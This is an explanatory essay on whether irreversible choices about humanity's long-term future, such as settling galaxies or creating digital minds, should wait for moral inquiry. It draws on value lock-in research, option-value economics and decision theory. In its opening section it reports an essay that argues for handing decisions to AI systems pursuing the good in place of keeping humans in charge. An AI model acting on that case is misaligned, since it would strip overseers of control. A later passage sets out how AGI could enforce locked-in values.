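# Should irreversible decisions about humanity's long-term future wait until we know what is good?

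## The question and the terms it needs

In the ethics of the long-term future, an irreversible commitment is a decision that later people cannot undo, or can undo only with extreme difficulty. Ordinary politics involves few of these, since parliaments can repeal laws and cities can tear down motorways. But some philosophers and economists argue that humanity could soon make much larger commitments, which would settle who uses the affectable universe and for what. The affectable universe is the part of the universe that something leaving Earth now could still reach. Many of these philosophers and economists also doubt that anyone yet knows the best use of it.

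The first question is whether irreversible commitments about resources on this scale should wait until people have inquired further into the facts and into what is good. The second is whether, if people do wait and reflect, the values they arrive at should decide the matter. Someone could answer yes to the first and no to the second. A person who thinks humanity is ignorant but basically decent will want a delay and will then trust the result, while a person who thinks human values are largely an accident may see little point in refining them. One essay in Forethought's newsletter defends handing decisions to AI systems that pursue the good, partly because human values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway, so keeping humans in charge would not keep today's values in charge. The same essay suggests a compromise in which current values govern the space around Earth and distant regions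 are used to produce as much value as possible.

### Three commitments of this kind

If a government or a company launched small probes at close to the speed of light to build an industrial base wherever they landed, a later government that regretted the launch would have to chase them. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send such probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies outside it. The stakes are large because almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, as a companion essay, *How to make the future better*, notes. People disagree about whether settlement would be a good thing. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argues in *Risks of Astronomical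 Future Suffering* (2011) that it would more likely increase total suffering than decrease it.

The mass creation of digital minds is another case. A digital mind runs as software on a computer, whether its makers copied it from a human brain or designed it from scratch. They could duplicate it like any other program and choose what the duplicates want. Reversing course would be hard partly for moral reasons. If these minds can suffer and want to go on existing, switching off a trillion of them may mean killing a trillion beings. In an 80,000 Hours interview on navigating an intelligence explosion, MacAskill said he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

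Another example is a self-enforcing constitution, where a ruling group writes down how the world is to run and has AI systems enforce that text against everyone, including later rulers who want to change it.

### What there is to wait for

A society that postponed such decisions might be waiting for facts, such as whether a given kind of software feels anything or whether the inhabitants of a star system could hold off an attacker. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi writes that choosing the future at all would take a lot of knowledge about the long-run consequences of different courses of action, and he leaves open whether people could acquire it.

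It could also be waiting for moral answers. Suppose everyone agreed that a star system could support either a vast number of short, pleasant lives or a much smaller number of long, varied ones, and agreed on what each life would feel like to the person living it. They might still not know which to choose. This doubt about what is right or good is called moral uncertainty, and it can remain even when the relevant facts are known.

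What would count as a moral answer depends on the nature of morality, which is disputed. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. A realist can hold that torturing a child for amusement would be wrong even if every person alive approved of it. Moral antirealism denies this. An antirealist may say that a person who calls the torture wrong is expressing deep opposition to it, and that there is no further fact for the judgement to match. On the realist view, ethical inquiry can discover moral truths, much as astronomy can discover facts about the stars. An antirealist can value inquiry too, but will usually describe it as finding out what one would care about after learning more and thinking better. Tomasik doubts that there is a moral truth, on grounds of simplicity, and adds that even if there were one, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than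 the best humans in every domain) might not care about it. He observes that plenty of brilliant people know what farm animals go through and eat meat anyway. His point about motivation applies whether or not realism is true, because people might learn what is good during a delay and still not act on it.

Finally, the wait could be for better reasoners. The long reflection is a proposed period of centuries or much longer in which a safe humanity works out what is of value. A 2019 research agenda, which the EA Forum's article *Long reflection* drew on, describes people doing this "perhaps with the aid of improved cognitive ability". Waiting for better reasoners differs from waiting for answers, because a society could make progress towards better reasoning without debating ethics at all, by improving education or the brain itself. But people would have to use their present minds to judge which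 changes to a mind count as improvements.

How long to wait depends on whether the aim is completed inquiry or enough inquiry. Inquiry is complete when no relevant question remains open, which may never happen, and perhaps nobody would recognise it if it did. There has been enough inquiry when more would probably not change the decision, or would not change it by enough to justify the delay. A crew deciding whether to dismantle a planet for its materials needs to know whether anything lives there, but may not need a full biology of what it finds. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill recommends many centuries of reflection to make sure that "we've really figured things out", wording that could support either reading. That philosophy never finishes is a serious objection to waiting for completed inquiry, but a much weaker one to waiting for enough.

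### How a decision could become permanent

The question would not be pressing if later generations could always change course, as history suggests they can. The Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky gives several reasons why emperors and dictators who wanted to keep their societies unchanged for ever failed. They died, and much changed in each handover. New generations replaced the old ones. No government could monitor everything, and droughts and shortages upset its plans. Many modern governments also wanted improvement rather than permanence. Karnofsky thinks that sufficiently advanced technology could weaken or remove all of these causes, but he is less sure about another, attack by rival societies.

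Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the most detailed version of this argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say little about how likely anyone is to do this.

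The argument starts with the limits of writing, which preserves little of what people thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology, but a stored digital mind could answer such questions. Keeping the record intact requires error correction. If an archive holds many copies of a file and random damage strikes them independently, the chance that the damage alters most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. An institution can also protect computation by repeating each step on separate hardware. Keeping the error rate constant over *w* operations this way increases the total work only in proportion to *w* log *w*. The damage isn't independent if a meteor destroys the whole computer, so the institution would keep copies in many places.

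Error correction does not protect against changes that arise when an AI system works as intended. A system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning may change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution frequently reset its systems to an earlier, tested state, and that less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For a hard decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original, brief them differently and let them debate. An institution that feared change enough could forbid some lines of philosophical thought altogether. If moral realism is true, institutions that take philosophy seriously might all converge on similar conduct, and only those that refused to investigate certain questions could preserve arbitrary values.

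Disruption from outside is the remaining threat. The three researchers argue that an institution with uncontested economic and military dominance could staff every essential function with loyal AI systems and watch everyone else closely enough to prevent a revolt. Alien civilisations could still overthrow it, and usable resources would eventually run out. The researchers regard the parts of their argument about memory and outside disruption as solid. They are less certain that people could give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from shifting. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

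Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values controls the future indefinitely. A ruler with permanent power could change things but never does, so Toby Ord's phrase in *The Precipice* (2020) for key aspects of the future, "almost impossible to change", does not quite fit. Finnveden and colleagues therefore define a lock-in event by how much it reduces uncertainty about values. After the event, powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than they might have come to hold before it, and they are very unlikely to adopt any from outside that set. MacAskill considers this the best definition available, though he notes that it does not specify how large the reduction must be. It also does not distinguish a government that rashly locks in its first guess from a thoughtful society that has reflected so long that it will probably not change its mind, a drawback that Finnveden and colleagues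 acknowledge.

In MacAskill's account of the self-enforcing constitution, the rulers build an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. They put it in charge, or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. They store copies of its neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many locations. As the enforcing systems learn and change, the rulers reload the original to check that the others still aim to enforce the constitution, as if Americans could summon Madison and Hamilton to rule on the US Constitution. A single country could do this without a world government, and two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, provided each could verify what the other's machines would do.

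Other routes need no constitution. For example, people who stopped ageing could stay in power indefinitely. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to make an AI copy of his personality in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. The historical evidence on how much rulers' deaths matter is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite a then unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, in which the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing.

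Rulers might also design the beings who succeed them. Most new beings may be artificial, with preferences that somebody chose, and a regime could keep power without coercion if its population were designed to love it. MacAskill worries that views could become fixed even without a dictator. If moral views improve partly because the young disagree with the old, parents and companies that pass on their own opinions perfectly would end the improvement. A zealot able to edit his own mind might also choose to become so certain of his religion that no evidence would change his view.

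Such plans would be disrupted less often in a world that had already made every important invention, or in which a single power had no rivals. They could also be permanent despite rivals if defence is much easier than attack. Past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, did not last. But if whoever holds a star system can keep it, the first division of the stars could shape every later one. If each system went to whoever reached it first, the groups that were strongest at the time of settlement would stay strong. An auction would favour whoever was richest when it was held.

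A commitment can also become permanent gradually. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return might therefore come well before the technology for permanent control exists. Finnveden and colleagues add that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. If the chance is one in a thousand per year, the probability of having avoided it is about 37 per cent after a thousand years and less than 0.01 per cent after ten thousand. A society could avoid this by reducing the yearly chance towards zero and keeping it there, but that would itself be a kind of stability.

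MacAskill estimates that the spread in how valuable the future might be will narrow by about a third this century, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This personal estimate relies on his expectation that AGI will arrive within a few decades and speed up technology enormously.

### The doubt that anything stays fixed

The economist Robin Hanson rejects an important step in this reasoning. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, he argues that a long life is far from sufficient for stable values, because firms, cities and nations are already roughly immortal and their values often change greatly. Software does not die either, yet programmers keep altering it, and it decays. He thinks one power could impose its values everywhere only if something like a sudden leap by a single AI past all its competitors occurred, which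 he considers unlikely. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he argues that human culture is pliable enough to change values quickly without AI.

Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes three claims that it treats as the basis of MacAskill's book: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity".

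Hanson's examples show that longevity is not enough. They are weaker evidence about an institution built to resist change, because no firm has been able to consult an exact copy of its founder or reset its staff every morning. Finnveden and colleagues describe a design that nobody has built, and they admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift. Much would therefore depend on whether those in power wanted permanence enough to commit the resources it required.

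Even if values drift, later people may not be able to undo what earlier people did. Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer. In space, settlers who used every resource to reproduce and claim more territory might displace those who wanted resources for anything else. Karnofsky also thinks competition could make the long run predictable, with hard-working and aggressive beings filling most of the galaxy.

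Drift therefore affects the case for waiting in two ways. If no arrangement lasts, some early mistakes would be less serious, because later people could correct them. But a society that postponed its decisions would keep changing while it waited, and the people who finally decided might not share the values of those who chose to wait.

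## Damming a valley and the value of waiting to learn

Economists worked on a smaller version of this question in the 1970s, when governments had to decide whether to build dams and roads on wild land. Reiling and Anderson's *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* mentions two very contentious projects, a hydroelectric dam in Hell's Canyon and the Tellico Dam, where the dispute concerned a small fish called the snail darter. Under cost-benefit analysis, the standard method, a project passes if its total expected gains are larger than its total expected losses. Analysts who did not know what the wild land would be worth in the future tended to use an average.

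*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that this can be a mistake when the project is permanent and people will know more later. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they do not mind risk.

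### The dam and the survey

Suppose a dam yields 10 units of benefit in each of two periods and can never be removed. The undammed valley yields nothing in period one. In period two it is worth 40 or 0, with equal chance, depending on whether its plants have medical uses. Botanists will finish a survey between the two periods and announce the answer.

| Plan | Total if the valley is worth 40 | Total if it is worth 0 | Average |
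|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Preserve for good | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Wait, then build whatever the survey finds | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, then follow the survey | 40 | 10 | 25 |

An analyst who compares averages and ignores the survey finds that building now and preserving for good are both worth 20. But a government that waits can keep the valley if it is valuable and build if it is not, which is worth 25 on average. The additional 5 is the quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open because one expects to learn something before making it. All 5 comes from the half of cases in which the valley is worthless, because the government learns this from the survey and builds the dam, getting 10 instead of nothing.

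In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) define it the same way, as the value of leaving the land alone to someone who will use the information, minus the value to someone who will not. They describe it as a tax on immediate development that would lead a planner who ignores future information to the right decision. Such a planner would build at once if the dam's power in period one were worth more than 10, while a planner who counts on the survey would do so only if it were worth more than 15. At 16, building now gives 26 and waiting gives 25, so the government should build despite the irreversibility. Arrow and Fisher accepted this. They thought planners should count irreversibility against a project and then weigh costs and benefits as usual.

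The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis, prefers a slightly different measure: how much waiting gains over the better of the two immediate commitments. If power in period one is worth 12, building now gives 22 and waiting gains only 3 by this measure, while Fisher and Hanemann's figure is still 5. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise distinguishes this option value from the value of information in the whole decision, which bounds it.

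### What the example depends on

If the botanists could never find out what the plants were good for, waiting would be worth no more than deciding today. The OECD makes the general point that delay gains nothing when nothing can resolve the ignorance. So anyone who wants to postpone a decision about the galaxies until people know what is good has to claim that people can make progress on that question and will make some before the decision is due.

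The botanists also learn about the valley whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, where only development produces the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. When people can learn only by developing, the case for some development is stronger, but how much they need depends on how quickly the information comes. One exploratory well may be enough to find out, without building an oilfield. Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is often more relevant for wild land, because scientists can study a forest's plants without felling it.

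Sometimes acting and waiting are both irreversible, as in the OECD's example of global warming. A government that postpones cutting emissions avoids spending money it could never recover, but the planet warms in the meantime, and that may be permanent too. Postponing the settlement of space has a similar drawback, since some galaxies will move out of reach during the delay.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their results only for all-or-nothing choices or for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount developed. When a planner can choose any amount and benefits do not rise in proportion, the prospect of learning does not always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the prospect of learning favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised. It may not do so when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

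The size of the quasi-option value varies from case to case. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty about their value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, 158 people surveyed about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa wanted compensation for giving up the chance to learn more that was over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement.

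### When the chooser misreads the news

So far the government has always understood the survey correctly. Suppose instead that it misreads the result with probability *e*, whichever way the result goes. If the valley is worth 40, it preserves the valley with probability 1 − *e* and gets 40, and otherwise builds and gets 10. If the valley is worthless, it builds with probability 1 − *e* and gets 10, and otherwise keeps a worthless valley. The average is

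½[40(1 − *e*) + 10*e*] + ½[10(1 − *e*)] = 25 − 20*e*.

This falls below 20 once *e* exceeds 0.25. For example, if the government misreads the survey four times in ten, following it yields 17, which is less than building at the start would have yielded.

A government that knew its own error rate would do better. If it read that the valley was worthless, it would know there was still a chance of *e* that the valley was worth 40. Preserving would then be worth 40*e* on average, against 10 for the dam, so it would preserve the valley anyway if *e* were above 0.25. It would also preserve the valley after good news unless *e* were above 0.75, in which case it would do better by doing the opposite of what it read. With *e* between 0.25 and 0.75, it would therefore preserve the valley whatever it read, and get 20 on average. In this example, waiting is worse than deciding at once only if the government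 trusts its reading of the survey more than it should.

That result depends on the tie between building and preserving. If power in period one were worth 12, building now would yield 22, and it would be the better plan whenever the error rate was above 0.15, even for a government that knew it was prone to error. In either case, the strength of the argument for waiting depends on how well later decision-makers will judge and how well they will know their own limits, and psychologists have found that people are often overconfident.

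### Good's theorem on free evidence

The dam example illustrates a general result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose you are considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. You can work out its chance of winning from the fact that a champion will ride it, or from that fact together with much else you know. On one view of probability, both answers are correct relative to their evidence. Ayer asked why you should then prefer to bet using the answer based on more evidence.

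Good answered that a rational agent who can make a free observation before choosing should expect to do at least as well by making it, and strictly better unless the same act would be best whatever she saw. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Janina Hosiasson had given a closely related argument in 1931.

The proof compares two ways of choosing. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the probability of observation *k* multiplied by the expected utility of act *j* given that observation. An agent who does not look must choose one act for all the observations, while an agent who looks can choose the best act for each. The proof then needs only that

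Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*).

After period one, preserving the valley contributes 20 if the news is good and 0 if it is bad, while building the dam contributes 5 either way. Choosing the best act for each piece of news gives 20 + 5 = 25, while the best single act, preserving, gives 20. Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation in *Don't Look Now*. If each American state gets the tax regime that suits it best, total income cannot be lower than under any single national regime.

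The theorem has several conditions. The observation must be free in every sense, including time and lost opportunities, and making it must not change anything that affects how well the acts turn out. The agent must maximise expected utility and update by conditionalisation, which means that her new probability for a hypothesis is the probability she previously gave it supposing that what she has now learned were true. She must also expect to do both. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to agents who learn from uncertain information. A survey that is often wrong is therefore not a counterexample, provided that the reader knows how often it is wrong.

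Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem does not guarantee that looking will turn out well. Ahmed and Salow stress that a tip can mislead, and that looking is better only in expectation, as judged by the probabilities the agent had beforehand. An agent who starts with foolish probabilities will therefore get a poor estimate of what inquiry is worth.

### Where free evidence can hurt

Other people may react to what someone learns, or to the fact that she has learned it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) cites work going back to 1971 on how such reactions can make everyone worse off. If everybody learned which houses would burn down next year, nobody could buy fire insurance for those houses. Similarly, rival powers might agree to share the stars if they did not know which of them would get there first, and a survey that identified the winner could end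 the negotiations.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found a gap in the proof with a version of Newcomb's problem. An open box holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if he expected you to take only that box, and has left it empty if he expected you to take both. You may look inside the closed box before choosing. Suppose you are sure that you will refuse to look and will take only the closed box. Then you are also nearly sure that it is full, and Good's formula puts the value of looking at almost $1,001,000, since you would see the million and take both boxes. But the predictor has probably left the closed box empty for someone who looks and takes both. Brian Skyrms has argued that letting the hypotheses describe what each act would cause can repair the proof.

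Ahmed and Salow offer a different counterexample, a clock with sixty positions, no markings and a single hand. A glance tells you the hand's position to within one place. You can buy a bet that the position is odd, a bet that it is even, or neither. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Without looking, you would buy neither. If you look and the hand is at 53, you can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so you give "even" a probability of two-thirds and buy that bet, which loses. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, so you know in advance that looking will cost you 60 cents. The example works only if you cannot tell exactly what your evidence is, because otherwise you could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow admit that this description of what you learn from a glance is controversial.

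In practice, mistakes in handling evidence probably matter more for waiting. Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed that the theorem can fail for people who forget, indulge in wishful thinking, cling to old beliefs, fail to imagine possibilities or take signals at face value. The overconfident government in the valley takes its reading of the survey at face value.

### Learning what one values

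Good's theorem applies to learning facts while the agent's utilities, the numbers that represent how much she values each outcome, stay the same. It therefore doesn't help someone who knows exactly what a star system could support but cannot decide which use of it would be best. London and Mohseni set out to prove a similar result for value refinement, or working out one's own values in finer detail.

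In their illustration, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild. Both claim it, and each can either divide it or fight for the whole at the risk of getting nothing. Whatever one gains, the other seems to lose. After thinking it over or talking, they notice that there are several ways to divide the orange. The arborist mainly wants the seeds, to grow more of the plant, and the baker wants the rind for pastries. If the arborist takes the seeds and the baker takes the rind, both do better than under the vague division they first had in mind.

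London and Mohseni model this as a binary refinement. The agent starts with an act *A* and uses a distinction she had not considered to split it into two more specific acts, "*A* in way *B*₁" and "*A* in way *B*₂". Further splits can produce any finite number of versions. She does not know what she will discover, but she assigns probabilities to the valuations she might end up with.

The main constraint on those expectations is the refinement reflection principle:

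*U*₀(*A*) = E[*q u*₁ + (1 − *q*) *u*₂].

Here *U*₀(*A*) is the value she gives the act now, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values she will give its two versions after reflection, and *q* is the probability she will then give to the first version if she does *A*. E is the average over everything she thinks she might conclude. She therefore values the act now as much as she expects, on average, to value it later. If she expected to think better of it after reflection, she should think better of it already. London and Mohseni also assume that she sees some chance that the two versions will differ in value.

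From this they prove that if she refines the act she would otherwise have chosen, the expected value of her best option strictly increases. Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 5. After reflection, she values getting the seeds at 9 and getting the rind at 1, and thinks each is equally likely if she leaves the details open. The average is still 5, but she can now choose the division worth 9. The proof is short because the larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and is greater if they differ. Good's theorem also guarantees a strict gain, but only when the evidence might change which act is best. Here the agent gains whenever she sees some chance that the two versions of the act she was about to choose differ in value.

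She gains only if she can carry out the better version. A government might distinguish settlers who will found a democracy from those who will found a tyranny but still have no way to send only the first group.

Refinement can also help someone whose own values conflict. A doctor who cares about honesty and compassion may think she has to choose between a blunt truth and a kind lie, until she finds a way to tell the truth that is both kinder and more honest than either. She can then act without deciding how to weigh honesty against compassion. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some chance of resolving a dilemma like this, though it may be very small, if the agent does not rule out such an option beforehand.

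### Conflict and bargaining

Since free information can hurt people in conflict, London and Mohseni ask whether value refinement can too. They begin with a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player has two acts, and one player splits one of hers into two versions. The new versions' payoffs differ from the original act's by random amounts that average zero. If both players prefer the same version, she stops using the other, and the pair keep the improvement. If they disagree, London and Mohseni argue, the expected combined payoff does not fall. The expected combined payoff in the best equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player would change alone) therefore rises above zero.

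The result concerns the total payoff, so one player could still lose. London and Mohseni state the theorem for changes in payoff that are not perfectly opposed, but their proof makes a stronger assumption, that what helps one player does not tend to hurt the other. Without that assumption, a general who thought harder about how to attack might find a method that helped his own side slightly and devastated the enemy. They also exclude games such as chess, whose rules keep the players' interests opposed however finely they think.

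Their bargaining result is closer to the story of the orange. Two people divide something according to Nash's solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without agreement. At first they can only split the whole thing, but after refinement they can split its two components separately. Suppose the arborist puts 0.9 of her weight on seeds and 0.1 on rind, and the baker does the reverse. If they halve both components, each gets 0.5. If she takes all the seeds and he takes all the rind, each gets 0.9. If they put the same weight on seeds, they have nothing to trade. London and Mohseni prove that both bargainers should expect to gain as long as there is some chance that their weights differ, and that the expected gain is largest when their weights are exactly opposed.

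One doubtful step in the proof assumes that under Nash's solution no bargainer loses when more deals become possible, which is not true in general. For example, a new deal worth 100 to one side and 70 to the other would replace a deal worth 75 to each, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, and the second side would lose 5. This can't happen to the arborist and the baker, because their positions mirror each other, but it might happen to rival powers with very unequal prospects.

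### Whose standard the gain meets

London and Mohseni conclude that rational choice has two stages, "refine, then maximize". Their single-agent theorem measures the gain from refining by the values the agent holds afterward, so it does not by itself prove that humanity should reflect before it irreversibly decides how to use the stars.

Suppose the two ways of dividing the orange are equally good for the arborist, worth 5 each, and thinking about them only confuses her. She comes to value one at 9 and the other at 1, and beforehand she had no idea which she would favor. Her average valuation of each is still 5, so she satisfies the reflection principle, and the theorem gives the same gain of 4 as before, even though she is no better off. Good's theorem avoids this problem because it uses the same utilities to evaluate both plans. When the utilities themselves change, we need some other reason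 to think the later ones are better.

A moral realist will find this gap especially wide. A prison governor who enjoys cruelty could refine "punish the prisoners" into two methods, learn which he enjoys more, and gain by the theorem's measure. An antirealist may more readily accept a standard based on the agent's own values, but she still has to explain why people's judgement after reflection should overrule their earlier one.

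The reflection principle also excludes some changes that matter a great deal over long periods. If a woman expects that a year in a sect will make her adore its leader, she expects to value obeying him more than she does now. This violates the principle, so the theorem does not apply to her. London and Mohseni deliberately set aside experiences that transform people's preferences, and study how agents specify more precisely the commitments they already endorse. A society that reflected for centuries would probably change more than that.

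### When to stop inquiring

The single-agent theorem also assumes that refinement costs nothing. If that were always true, and each new distinction might still reveal a difference in value, an agent would never have a reason to stop. London and Mohseni therefore add a fixed cost *c* for each step and suppose that the expected gains Δ₀, Δ₁, Δ₂, … shrink steadily towards zero. The best policy is then to keep refining until the next step's expected gain is less than *c*. If the expected gains are 8, 4, 2 and 1 and each step costs 1.5, the agent should take three steps, for an expected net gain of 14 − 4.5 = 9.5. If *c* is greater than even the first expected gain, the agent should act at once.

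Economists have a similar rule for investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) concluded that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information the firm would gain by waiting. Rules like these define precisely what it means to have inquired enough to act, even when the inquiry is incomplete.

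Without the assumption of shrinking gains, looking only one step ahead can lead someone to stop an inquiry too early. Suppose an inquiry has two steps that each cost 1. The first is worth nothing by itself but makes possible a second worth 10. Someone who looks only one step ahead will stop immediately and miss a net gain of 8. Much research is like this. Researchers may have to study how brains produce experience for decades before they learn anything that would change a decision about digital minds.

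The rule also relies on the inquirer's own estimate of what the next step will bring. For the valley, that estimate came from a known chance of one half and two known values, 40 and 0. Nobody has comparable numbers for the question of which lives are best. People who have never thought hard about that question may expect to gain very little by starting, and under the rule they should then build.

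## Filling galaxies with happy digital minds and what would have to be known first

Suppose a group of people with the necessary technology decide to send probes to every galaxy they can reach and turn all the matter there into computers. The computers would run whatever minds produce the most happiness per unit of energy. Carl Shulman introduced the word "hedonium" in 2012 for matter arranged like this. If the plan worked, classical utilitarians, who judge an outcome by its total happiness minus its total suffering, would consider the result close to the best possible outcome. Nobody could reverse the plan once the probes had left.

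The group would have to be right about a good many things.

| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Running the right program is enough to produce experience | The computers feel nothing |
| The group can tell which programs feel pleasure, and how much | The minds may feel very little, or suffer |
| Every copy of a happy mind adds another happy experience | Only the first copy counts |
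| Physics offers no better time or method | Much of the possible happiness is lost |
| Nobody else lives in these galaxies or will contest them | The group destroys inhabited worlds or starts wars |
| Happiness is the only thing that makes a life good | The minds lack friendship, knowledge or whatever else matters |
| Creating more happy lives makes the world better | The project achieves little or nothing |
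| Enough happiness makes up for any suffering on the way | Some of the harm is beyond compensation |
| Many copies of one life are as good as many different lives | The future is much poorer than it could have been |

### What experiments could tell them

Engineers could answer most of the questions about physics. They can measure how much energy a computation takes and test probes inside the solar system before sending any further. Physicists could help the group decide when to run the minds. Erasing information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling, so some researchers have suggested that a civilisation should save its resources and do its computing in the distant future. Others dispute the details. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest that people who care less about later years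 could sacrifice much of the future's value, perhaps by computing early.

Telescopes might find other civilisations but could not rule them out. Light from a galaxy a billion light years away left it a billion years ago, so we could not see a civilisation that arose there more recently. This uncertainty matters even to a group that would win any fight, because if someone else will eventually settle a galaxy, the group has to compare its plan with theirs rather than with an empty galaxy.

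Consciousness is much harder to study. Researchers can compare a person's brain activity with what she reports feeling, but a program can print "I am happy" whether or not it feels anything. Suppose surgeons replaced a volunteer's neurons one at a time with chips that sent exactly the same signals. She would go on saying that she felt fine whether or not her experience had vanished, because the chips would drive her speech just as the neurons had. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the right computation is enough for consciousness. Philosophers can argue that one answer is more plausible, but perhaps nobody will ever know.

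Counting copies raises the same problem. If a computer runs the same blissful hour twice, there may be two blissful experiences or only one. No measurement could settle which, because the two runs would be identical. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Nick Bostrom argued against the view that there is only one.

### What needs argument

The moral assumptions are hard to test partly because the rival theories so often have the same implications in ordinary life. Hedonists think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect how well a life goes. Objective list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and preference theorists care about whether people get what they want. Giving a poor family money or medicine is good on all three theories. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the theories conflict when someone can design minds from scratch. Designers could make minds that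 live in permanent bliss and know nobody, or minds that get everything they want and feel almost nothing.

Population ethics, the study of how the number of lives affects the value of an outcome, raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the energy of one star could support either a thousand minds with a welfare of 2 each or ten minds with a welfare of 100 each. The online introduction *Population Ethics* surveys five major approaches. One of them, the total view, adds up everyone's welfare, so the thousand minds are better, by 2,000 to 1,000. A critical-level view subtracts a threshold from each mind's welfare before adding. If the threshold is 5, the ten minds are worth 950 and the thousand are worth −3,000. Creating the thousand would then be worse than leaving the star unused, even though each of them enjoys its life.

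Philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every one of several principles that look obvious, but the proofs don't show which principle to give up. Most of the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's theorems assume that making some happy people happier can make up for someone else's suffering. Simon Knutsson rejects this assumption. He thinks such trades are immoral and that the theorems are no problem for views like his. If he is right, people who filled galaxies with digital minds could not justify the suffering of some by making the happy ones even happier. Decades of inquiry might clarify this disagreement without resolving it.

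### Value as a product of factors

*No Easy Eutopia* is about how much people would lose by getting such questions wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare possible futures with the best feasible one, which they define as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90 per cent of that value, and a "mostly-great" one has at least half. They define these values through gambles, so a future is worth half as much as the best if getting it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the best and extinction.

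Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, wonderfully happy and at peace, with little suffering among animals. They think this society could contain a moral catastrophe that its inhabitants never noticed, even though many people would call it close to ideal. Many past societies contained such catastrophes, including slavery and the subjugation of women, which often seemed normal at the time, even to some of the victims. By most moral outlooks, something in the present world is catastrophic too, though people disagree about what it is. An opponent of abortion will point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and someone who cares about animals to the tens of billions in factory farms.

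They list many ways in which a rich and contented society could go wrong:

- If people own digital minds as they own software, the minds may live much worse lives than they could have. If the minds get votes, they may soon outnumber humans and control everything, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance.
- If people divide the stars equally, many may go to owners who waste them. Leaving the stars as a nature reserve would be right on some environmentalist views and a colossal waste on others.
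- People might allow some suffering out of respect for autonomy when they should have prevented it, or ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural.
- The first generation able to do so might lock in values that it had not thought about.

They conclude that there is often no safe option, meaning one that is sure to turn out very well on most reasonable moral views.
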